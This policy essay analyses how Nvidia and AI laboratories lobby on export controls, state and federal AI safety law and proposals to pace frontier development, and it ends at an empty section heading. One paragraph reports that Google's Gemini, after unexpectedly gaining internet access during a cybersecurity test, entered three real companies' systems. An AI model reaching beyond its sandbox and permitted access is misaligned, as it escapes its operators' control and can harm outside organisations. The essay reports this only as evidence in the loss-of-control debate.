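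These counts show how many interviews a route came up in, not how much influence companies gain through it. Showing interviewees a list probably also prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly through their own contacts, and spoke to them before most AI laws had taken effect. At the time, most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Two years later, however, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) described the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

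### What companies put in writing

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before issuing a rule. If companies win by overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their comments should contain a lot of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 comments about 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had labeled by hand.

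Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organizations. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but 64% of their self-citations were to papers that had not passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Thirty-eight organizations of various kinds accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

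Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that businesses capture regulators through superior information. They add that citing so little conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. Both points depend on citations being a fair measure of evidence. A laboratory that describes how its own model behaved may cite nobody and still give officials information that no university could. The study also did not examine what each citation was for or, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule, whether it influenced anyone. Comments are also the most visible way to influence an agency, so a company that prefers private meetings would leave little trace in these data.

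*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on a 2003 study of file-sharing networks by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who saw that engineers could design software to escape copyright law. Yew and Judge argue that companies can also use technology to influence laws that don't exist yet, and they give safety testing as an example. In their account, companies present their tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger protection, so voluntary commitments based on those tests look sufficient. Yet the same companies, they say, describe the science of testing as too young to support binding rules. More research then makes the voluntary system look more credible, which makes it easier to delay legislation.

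In his 2024 response to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, Amodei called the youth of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023. These positions can be consistent, because a company can replace a flawed test next month, while a legislature may take years to amend a law. The argument becomes suspicious if the company never says how good the tests would have to be before it accepted a binding rule.

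Yew and Judge do not claim that safety tools fail or that companies develop them for show. They collect examples that fit their argument and do not look for cases in which voluntary safety work led to stricter law, such as SB 53. That law, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks much like those that leading laboratories had already adopted voluntarily. Yew and Judge's examples also do not show what would have happened if the companies had not been involved. For example, Google asked the European Union in 2021 to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law contains a partial exemption, but many independent programmers also wanted one.

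Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the argument that safety rules would let China win the AI race. He quotes AI companies' responses to a White House request for advice in March 2025. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, and said that state laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic used the rivalry to argue for removing obstacles to building power supplies, but also for more oversight, by giving the government the ability to test powerful models quickly.

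Abiri thinks the case for deregulation fails even on its own terms. The performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules may get only a brief lead in return. The objection that a narrow lead makes every month more valuable assumes that safety rules slow development, which Abiri disputes, and that China isn't slowed similarly by its own rules. China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and made companies register their algorithms.

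Abiri makes a legal argument using selected quotations. He did not measure how often companies mention China or whether doing so changed any law. Politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz also make the companies' argument about China, and the White House had asked for advice on keeping America dominant in AI, so the companies were partly telling officials what those officials had asked to hear. The submissions are therefore good evidence of what the companies thought would persuade officials, but weak evidence of what the companies believe.

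### A charge that can fit any position

Critics can accuse a company of self-interest whatever it does about a safety rule. If it opposes the rule, they can say that it wants to avoid oversight. If it supports the rule, they can say that it wants to shut out smaller rivals, and if it stays silent, that it is lobbying in private. Because the accusation can be made in every case, it isn't evidence of the company's motives. Some readers will see SB 53, for example, as a state holding companies to their promises, while others will see it as leading laboratories imposing their existing practices on everyone else.

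Experts disagree about whether weak rules or rules that shut out competitors are the greater danger. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of the three said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, but opposes a central regulator, partly because doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could also capture it to protect themselves from AI. Dickinson fears that new rules would entrench the largest firms, and prefers to rely on existing law, much as Huang and Zuckerberg do.

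Companies can also use accusations of regulatory capture to their own advantage. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses that term for industries that warn of capture in order to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some corporate warnings about capture that serve the company's own interests.

The details of a rule can help show whom it favors. Suppose a license costs $20 million a year in tests and paperwork, regardless of company size. Anthropic, which takes in about $68 billion a year, would pay 0.03% of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay 20%, or nothing if the rule exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. A leading laboratory that wanted to shut out rivals would be expected to oppose that exemption, while one that wanted to avoid oversight would be expected to push for easier or voluntary tests.

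| Evidence | If companies want weak rules | If leading companies want to shut out rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes they ask for in private | Voluntary tests, broad exemptions, self-assessment | Fixed costs or licenses, with no relief for small firms |
| Reaction of smaller competitors | Support or indifference | Opposition |
| Share prices when the rule becomes likely | Leaders and challengers both gain, if investors had feared something stricter | Leaders gain and challengers lose |
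| Results after several years | Companies behave much as before | Fewer new firms enter and prices stay high |

Drafts and lobbying records would be the most useful of these, because they show what a company asked for before anyone knew the outcome. Share prices have become more informative since Anthropic went public, although many of its challengers are still private. A company could also pursue both aims by supporting a license that is easy for it to get and hard for a newcomer.

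None of this evidence can show whether a rule serves the public. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can match a group's wishes even if the group hasn't captured anyone. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave 14 different goals for AI regulation. A license that keeps out careless newcomers may be worth the loss of competition if advanced models could cause a catastrophe, but otherwise it mainly protects the companies that already have one. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about whether capture has happened, even when they agree about who lobbied for what.

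The charge that commercial interest determines a company's position on regulation is more useful when critics predict that position in advance. If the charge is right, Nvidia should oppose both strict licensing and export controls, because its accounts suggest that it wants many customers and fast growth. A leading laboratory with large compute bills should prefer rules that also bind its challengers. If Nvidia supported licensing, or a leading laboratory asked for its smaller rivals to be exempt, that would count against the charge.

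## What has Nvidia said about AI risk, and what has it asked of governments?

Nvidia has fought tighter export controls and opposed new AI safety laws, as its accounts would suggest. A person can hold either position without the other. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants to rein in AI development, treated export controls and AI regulation as separate questions when Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. She said that, whatever people thought about regulating AI in general, she had not met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

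Export controls affect Nvidia more directly than safety laws do, because a blocked shipment may be a lost sale. Nvidia's position on export controls is also easier to check, because Congress has considered specific bills.

### Giving American buyers priority

The GAIN AI Act would have required chip suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD to offer powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them in China or any other country under a US arms embargo. If Nvidia could make 100 chips and Americans wanted 90, it could still sell 10 in China, and the Act would add little more than paperwork. If Americans wanted 110, Nvidia would have to sell all 100 at home. Its revenue that year might hardly change, but it couldn't supply its Chinese customers, who might switch to a competitor and not come back when supply improved.

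Nvidia argued that the Act would restrict global competition and was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American customers of chips, according to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a shortage, when a chip sent to China is often one that an American customer doesn't get. The exception is when the two buyers want different models made on different production lines. Nvidia still described its supply as constrained in August 2026.

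Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the Act, which would have restricted Nvidia and put both companies ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for its chips. Their support fits their commercial interest, so it is weak evidence that they were worried about China.

Supporters tried to attach the Act to the defense bill that Congress passes every year, which can include measures unlikely to pass on their own. On 3 December 2025, while Huang was in Washington meeting politicians, reports emerged that lawmakers had left the Act out. TTNews called this a major win for Nvidia's lobbying. But the White House had also lobbied against the Act, and its opposition may have been enough to keep it out of the bill. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much Nvidia contributed, particularly if it had helped persuade the White House to oppose the Act.

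Members of Congress have proposed several other limits on chip exports.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would feel it first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to confirm where exported AI chips are, and make exporters report suspected diversion | Chip suppliers |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales | Chip suppliers |
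| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled chips over the internet | Cloud companies |
| SAFE Act | Write existing limits on AI chip sales to China into law, which would make them harder for a president to lift | Chip suppliers |

The Remote Access Security Act would be a useful test of the cloud companies' motives. If it passed, they could lose Chinese customers who rent chips in their foreign data centers, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have improved their own supply of chips. A cloud company that supported both would be giving up some revenue for national security. Members of Congress are concerned about such rentals, and Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

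On 8 December 2025, days after the GAIN AI Act failed, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 was better than any chip Chinese companies made at the time. At Nvidia's usual margin, the payment would reduce its gross profit on each dollar of these sales from about 75 cents to about 50.

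Permission to sell in China has not given Nvidia revenue it can count on. Its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data center computing products there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), though Nvidia may still earn something from other products, such as graphics cards. Even when Nvidia has a license, Chinese companies may choose not to buy, or Beijing may stop them.

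In May 2025 Huang told investors that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion. Winning all of it would add about 12% to Nvidia's data center sales, which are running at $430 billion a year. In the earlier example, chip sales fell by 36% when customers' compute grew half as fast. On these rough figures, a worldwide slowdown would cost Nvidia about three times as much in sales as exclusion from China, although the Chinese market has probably grown since Huang's estimate.

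### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang argued that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Programmers write AI software for particular chips, and moving it to different ones takes time and money. If Chinese developers keep buying from Nvidia, they have less reason to adapt their software to Chinese chips, and suppliers such as Huawei earn less money to improve those chips. A ban on sales to China gives those suppliers a protected home market, and they might later compete with Nvidia elsewhere.

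This argument depends heavily on how determined the Chinese government is to become self-sufficient in chips. If it is determined, it will support Chinese suppliers whether or not Nvidia competes with them, and American sales would mostly add to China's compute. If it would tolerate dependence on cheaper or better American chips, sales could delay the growth of a Chinese competitor. Dependence gives the United States leverage only if it is willing to cut off supply later, and Nvidia would have a commercial reason to oppose that.

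In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House science official, accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of *distilling* Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on another model's answers. He said that Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips, Axios reported. If he was right, Moonshot stayed on American technology, as Huang hopes Chinese developers will, and still became a serious competitor to American laboratories. Huang could reply that Moonshot would have become one with Chinese chips too, only later, and that Nvidia would have lost the sale.

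Huang also told the Senate that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had helped to defeat a year earlier, had a similar purpose. Nvidia could share the law's aim and still object to the delays and legal risks of complying, but these should be small if it always serves American customers first.

### What Huang said about smuggling

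Huang's claims about smuggling are easier to check than his claims about catastrophe. In May 2025, he told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At the Senate hearing nineteen months later, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

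Huang's earlier assurance suited Nvidia, because evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for bills such as the Chip Security Act. Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China. Huang instead told senators that he had concentrated on technology and growth and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA’s place in geopolitics". He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

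If Huang's explanation is true, his denial looks more like self-serving belief than deliberate strategy. A company has little reason to investigate where a paying customer's chips end up. Internal documents could help show which it was, by revealing what Nvidia's staff had told Huang about diversion before he denied it. Scott said at the hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

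Huang's admission of smuggling went against Nvidia's interest in one sense, since it invites stricter controls. But it deserves only modest credit, because he was testifying after months of press reports and a denial would have been risky.

Nvidia has developed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggled chips. In August 2025 it had opposed building hidden controls or remote off switches into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. That objection is sensible for an off switch but weaker for a check on a chip's location. Yew and Judge would expect a company to offer a voluntary tool as a reason not to pass a law. Huang has gone somewhat further, telling the Senate that no company can stop smuggling alone and that industry and government must work together on it.

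### Lobbying in Washington

American companies must report each quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying and on which issues. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million from January to March 2026. It had reported $1.46 million for the previous quarter, according to QuiverQuant.

Annual lobbying totals are less certain. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million for 2025. CBS News published a total of $10.5 million, but Pritchard could not trace $3.7 million of it to any filing.

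Whether Nvidia spends more on lobbying than the AI laboratories depends on which payments one counts. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than Nvidia. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. Subtracting the $3.2 million that The Next Web reports for OpenAI and Anthropic would leave nearly $3 million for Nvidia, more than Anthropic spent, so the two outlets must have counted different payments.

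The issues Nvidia lobbied on are more informative than the amounts it spent. Its lobbying report for early 2026 named the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the next defense bill, but no bill on AI safety. Nvidia also reported lobbying on artificial intelligence in general under headings such as energy, competition and defense, where it said no specific legislation was pending. Any of these entries could include conversations about safety rules.

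This pattern could make sense even if a slowdown would cost Nvidia much more than losing the Chinese market, because companies lobby mainly on proposals that have a chance of passing soon. In early 2026 Congress was considering several export bills, and Amodei didn't publish his call for pacing until September. Nvidia's reports for later quarters would better show how much effort it puts into opposing safety laws.

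Four of the five lobbyists that Nvidia listed had previously worked in government. One had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, then the leading Republican on the House committee that handles export controls. Others had worked at the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security. Some people Wei and colleagues interviewed described such hiring as a route to influence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*, Nvidia was also forming a political action committee, which collects donations for candidates.

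Huang probably has more influence than any of the lobbyists, though lobbying reports don't put a value on his access to the administration. In his interview with Axios, he called Trump's senior advisers "incredible people" and said he wanted the president to succeed. During the Senate hearing, Trump criticized the senators questioning Huang and wrote that if they found nothing, Huang should be free to focus on growing Nvidia, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026).

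Nvidia also opposes separate state AI laws. On the day the GAIN AI Act's defeat became public, Huang told reporters that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and that a federal rule would be wisest. By September 2026 he wanted no new AI laws. He may have changed his mind, or he may have favored a federal rule only as an alternative to fifty sets of state rules. The second reading would fit a company that wants the weakest rules available, but it would also fit someone who thinks existing law is adequate and one unnecessary law is better than fifty.

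Huang accepts some voluntary measures. After a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, technology executives agreed to a statement of principles on AI safety. Zuckerberg had drafted the statement, and Huang helped win the laboratories' support, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Signing such principles would cost Nvidia almost nothing unless they led laboratories to buy fewer chips.

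### From "doomers" to zero risk

Huang attacked the laboratories' warnings long before the call for pacing. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, a claim Amodei called a lie. In January 2026, on the podcast *No Priors*, Huang said that respected people had done damage with "doomer" stories about the end of the world. He also argued that companies that ask governments for regulation have a conflict of interest, an objection that also applies to companies that ask not to be regulated.

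In July 2026 he told Axios that predictions that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs were "complete nonsense". He saw a greater danger in scaring workers and companies away from using AI. He gave the interview in Fort Worth, Texas, at the opening of part of a factory where Wistron makes AI systems for Nvidia, according to a companion Axios article.

Huang's next remarks came in September, after Amodei's essay, when Trump telephoned him on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and called the fear of AI a hoax. Accounts of Huang's reply differ. Dina wrote that he did not use the word himself and said only that apocalyptic predictions had no basis in science. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump he agrees the AI doomsayers are perpetrating a hoax* (2026) reported that he agreed with Trump and told him, "you saw through all of that". Huang also said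 of a slowdown that Nvidia was "not going to let that happen".

Huang appears to have said at the same event that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina dated this remark to August, but PC Gamer reported on the event on 15 September and placed it after Amodei's essay. Huang therefore probably made the remark only days before his interview with CBS News. In an excerpt the network released on 18 September, he said, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

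The corrected date makes a change of mind less likely. Huang also told CBS that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready or deliver anything unsafe. Both remarks fit his view that companies should hold back individually but not together. That view is consistent, but it leaves out the problem that a laboratory may hurry because its rivals do.

Huang's figure of zero was also narrower than some headlines suggested. He was asked whether AI would end the world by 2030, so he could still believe that serious accidents are possible or that the danger will grow later. But his answer left no room for error, unlike most such forecasts.

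At the White House lunch, Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings, according to Stan's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report that cited unnamed sources. Amodei answered that it was important to be honest. This is one of the few accounts of what Huang says about risk in private, and it matches what he says in public. That is some evidence against the idea that he secretly shares Amodei's fears, although someone who took that position for strategic reasons would also maintain it in front of the president and his competitors.

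Around the same time, Huang was leading an effort to rename AI "super intelligence", and Trump made this the government's preferred term. AI laboratories have long used "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, often when warning that people might lose control of them. Huang dismisses that warning while promoting the term. The belief that AI will be both extraordinarily capable and easy to control is good for chip sales, but many people who don't sell chips also hold it.

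### Huang's case against the warnings

Huang argues that speculative fears slow the adoption of useful technology. If AI could help doctors diagnose disease earlier, a hospital that avoids it because of alarming news stories may harm its patients. People who issue public warnings also face few consequences if their predictions turn out to be wrong. On *No Priors*, he went further, arguing that pessimism discourages the investment that would make AI safer.

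There is little sign so far that fear of AI has held back the industry. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year while its chief executive was among the most prominent people warning about AI. Nvidia doubled its sales and still couldn't meet demand, so customers' fear can hardly have limited its sales. Adoption might have been faster without the warnings in places where trust matters more, such as schools or hospitals. Pacing development would also leave people free to use existing models.

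Huang wants governments to avoid restricting AI on the basis of scenarios that have not happened. Suppose that a slowdown costs society *C* in delayed benefits and reduces the probability of a catastrophe by *d*, and that the catastrophe would cost *L*. The slowdown is worthwhile if

*d* × *L* > *C*

If the catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as the slowdown, the slowdown is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a slowdown would remove a tenth of it is at the break-even point. If the risk is zero, a slowdown cannot reduce it and is not worthwhile, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Huang's case against a slowdown is therefore overwhelming if he is right that the risk is zero, but much less certain if it is even 1 or 2%.

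The formula also shows why his complaint has some merit. If *L* is large enough, an invented scenario can justify almost any restriction, and nobody can measure *d*. Policymakers need some evidence that a danger is real before they act on it, and the dispute is partly about how much evidence they need.

Some loss-of-control scenarios have begun to happen on a small scale. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after unexpectedly gaining internet access. Google said that the model stopped each time it recognized that the systems were real, and that the company did not consider the incidents misalignment. The incidents were far from catastrophic, but they weaken the claim that loss of control is only science fiction.

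Huang's other main argument is that safety rules can shut out start-ups, and he urged policymakers to listen to more than "one or two" chief executives. An exemption for small companies would meet much of this objection, as in the earlier example of a license with a fixed cost.

Exemptions are harder to design for *open models*, which anyone can download and run. Huang correctly told the Senate that such models let researchers examine AI and improve its safety. But a developer can't recall an open model after finding a dangerous flaw, and users can remove its safeguards. Nvidia gains when many companies run their own models, because it then depends less on a few large buyers. In November it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open models, so restrictions on them could soon cost Nvidia more.

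### Is this Huang's view or Nvidia's?

Nobody can compare Huang's views on AI with those he held before he sold chips, but Nvidia's position dates back to at least September 2023, when its chief scientist, William Dally, told a Senate subcommittee that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. That same day, Nvidia joined other companies in making voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including testing models before release.

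Nvidia's data center sales were then about $10 billion a quarter, roughly a tenth of what they are now. Its message has changed much less than its sales, which suggests that the size of its financial stake doesn't determine its stance. But that stake gave Nvidia a reason to favor the same stance throughout, so the comparison can't show what Nvidia would say if it had no stake.

Other chip suppliers are only of limited use as a comparison with Nvidia. AMD lobbied on the Chip Security Act in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), but lobbying reports don't show which side a company took. Alphabet sells AI chips, and the head of its laboratory endorsed pacing AI development, which counts against a simple rule that chip sellers want faster development. But Alphabet earns far more from advertising and cloud services than from selling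 chips.

A change of chief executive might have offered a better test. Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026 and put Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, in charge, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.

The resignation was relevant to export controls but unrelated to his views on AI safety. Alice Huang had been an executive at Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China.

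Kress led Nvidia for eleven days before the company reinstated Huang on 23 November, after a unanimous board vote and input from senior levels of the US government. During that time, the trade compliance teams reported directly to her, according to *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026). The company's supply commitments kept growing, and it forecast another record quarter. This period of crisis management was too short to show whether she would have taken a different position on safety laws or the pace of development.

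She may have been more cautious about financing growth. She had reportedly questioned Nvidia's backing of loans to AI start-ups that buy its chips, asking how it chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress speaks up about recent leadership tumult*). These doubts concern credit risk rather than AI risk, though Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if it backed fewer loans.

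Nvidia has so far changed its approach to compliance more than its policy. Its board had formed a committee on national security and export controls before Huang returned, and on the day he came back the company announced a search for its first chief compliance officer. It then missed the 4 December deadline for its quarterly report because of problems with internal control over financial reporting (Combs 2026, *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline*). In his Senate statement, Huang promised to comply with whatever export policy the government chose. He also said America must win the global AI competition, and he mentioned AI safety only as something open models could improve.

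## What have AI laboratories said and sought, and does it serve their interests?

While Nvidia asked governments for fewer limits on its sales, some of its largest customers asked for limits on their own work. Dario Amodei published three sets of proposals in 2026, each stricter than the last, and the leaders of rival laboratories endorsed parts of them. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. The details of the proposals matter more than the speeches in judging that charge, because a rule meant to shut out competitors should look different from one meant to restrain the laboratories proposing it.

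### From testing models to blocking their training

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced AI models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was too high.

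Anthropic published a legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, at the same time. Its rules would apply only to models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ calculations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Many start-ups could afford that, so the company-size tests are mainly what would exempt them.

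In September, Amodei moved from testing finished models to slowing the improvement of new ones. Under his three-step plan, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But he wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and in November he estimated that the lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. American companies could therefore take an extra year or two without falling behind only if China also slowed or export controls widened the lead, which helps explain why he asks for both.

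*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after Dario Amodei's essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis followed in the evening, calling the direction correct but saying the details needed work. Altman also promised to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. He said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), so he had probably made up his mind before that afternoon.

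Endorsing the essay committed supporters to little, because few people agreed on what it would require. The Washington think tank IFP points out that "pacing" could cover many different policies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, goes further and says nobody knows what the word means. Supporters can therefore claim benefits that no policy would deliver, while opponents attack measures that nobody has proposed. Musk's record also shows how little an endorsement can bind someone, since he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on advanced AI and then founded xAI the same year.

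Amodei's November plan is more specific. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, it would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier of capability. They would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it. The government could block training as well as release. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

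The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, and for laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis, also that day, endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

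| Proposal | Main request | Whom it would bind | Effect on compute purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, June | Outside testing, and government power to block releases | Large developers of models above the compute threshold | No limit |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside laboratories, then coordinated limits on progress | Anthropic first, then other leading laboratories | A cap on research compute was one option |
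| Amodei, November | Government power to block training, and a wait before new models help build their successors | Companies at or near the frontier | No direct limit |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Shared limits on capability | Leading laboratories, with no named enforcer | No direct limit |

In September, Amodei raised two ways to pace frontier AI development. Regulators could limit the compute that laboratories spend on making models more capable, or they could block models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards. By November he preferred the second approach because it rewards companies for making models safer, not merely for slowing down. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* points out that a compute cap, unlike a capability threshold, would directly reduce demand for chips.

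The choice also suits Anthropic, which has committed to about $900 billion of compute and could end up paying for chips that a cap barred it from using. But the power to block training would expose it to some of the same loss. Its compute bills for the year to September 2027 average about $194 million a day. If a blocked training run left a quarter of that capacity idle for 75 days, Anthropic would waste about $3.6 billion, unless it could use the chips to serve customers.

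The waiting period would cost a laboratory little unless AI was already doing much of its research. Suppose a research project takes six months with the old model's help and four with the new model's. A laboratory that has to wait 75 days finishes about 41% of the work at the old speed and the rest in 2.4 months, so the project takes 4.8 months, about 20% longer. If the new model is so good that the project would take only one month, the same wait stretches it to three. (Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which would add 4% in the first case and 38% in the second.)

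Such a rule would therefore be hardest on the company whose new model speeds up its own research the most, so it is an odd choice for a leading laboratory that only wants to protect its lead. A laboratory that expected a rival to reach rapid self-improvement first would gain more from it.

### Do companies with similar needs want the same laws?

Anthropic has supported several state laws that would bind it. Amodei says the company helped to pass California's SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and a law in Illinois. All three mainly require safety disclosures that Anthropic was already largely making voluntarily, so they require little change from the company.

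OpenAI depends on rented compute as heavily as Anthropic does, but it was more reserved. In August 2025 it asked California's governor to treat a company as meeting state requirements if it had signed a European code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. It later spoke in favor of New York's law while still calling for a federal one. Meta called California's SB 53 a positive step after the governor signed it, but also set up political groups to elect state politicians friendlier to the AI industry.

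The companies have differed more over *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025, Google asked the White House for preemption, and OpenAI warned it about the burden of state laws. Amodei publicly fought an attempt that year to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would accept preemption only in return for a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal, and only on the safety issues the law covered. In November, Amodei asked for a federal law that would mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

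This last position is hard to explain by Anthropic's commercial interest. A national company usually prefers one set of rules to fifty, and Anthropic was by then much larger and had more to lose from conflicting state laws. OpenAI has moved in the same direction and now says it wants state legislation as well as national requirements. Neither company's need for compute fell between 2025 and late 2026, so compute needs can't explain why both became more willing to accept state rules.

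Positions on chip exports follow business models more closely. Anthropic supports the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, both of which Nvidia has lobbied on, and a third export bill, MATCH, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Tighter limits would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and might leave more chips for American buyers. They could also annoy Nvidia, which supplies Anthropic and owns shares in it, though Nvidia would struggle to punish such a large customer without hurting itself.

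Microsoft and Google rent out data centers around the world, and in early 2025 both objected to federal rules that would have restricted the export of AI chips to many friendly countries. Microsoft later backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Both positions suit a company that wants to fill its foreign data centers with chips and doesn't want to compete with China for them. OpenAI's recommendations in March 2025 fell between those of other laboratories and the cloud companies. OpenAI wanted to keep advanced chips from China while making it easier to sell American AI to most other countries.

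Compute needs explain these companies' views on safety law less well. Google and Meta both spend heavily on their own data centers and earn most of their money from advertising, yet Hassabis has endorsed coordinating the pace of development and Zuckerberg opposes it. The difference may come from their positions in the race, since Google has a leading laboratory and Meta is trying to catch up, and it may also come from the two men's personal views. Hassabis runs a laboratory inside a much larger company, and his endorsement doesn't commit Alphabet's cloud business to anything.

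### Lobbying and elections

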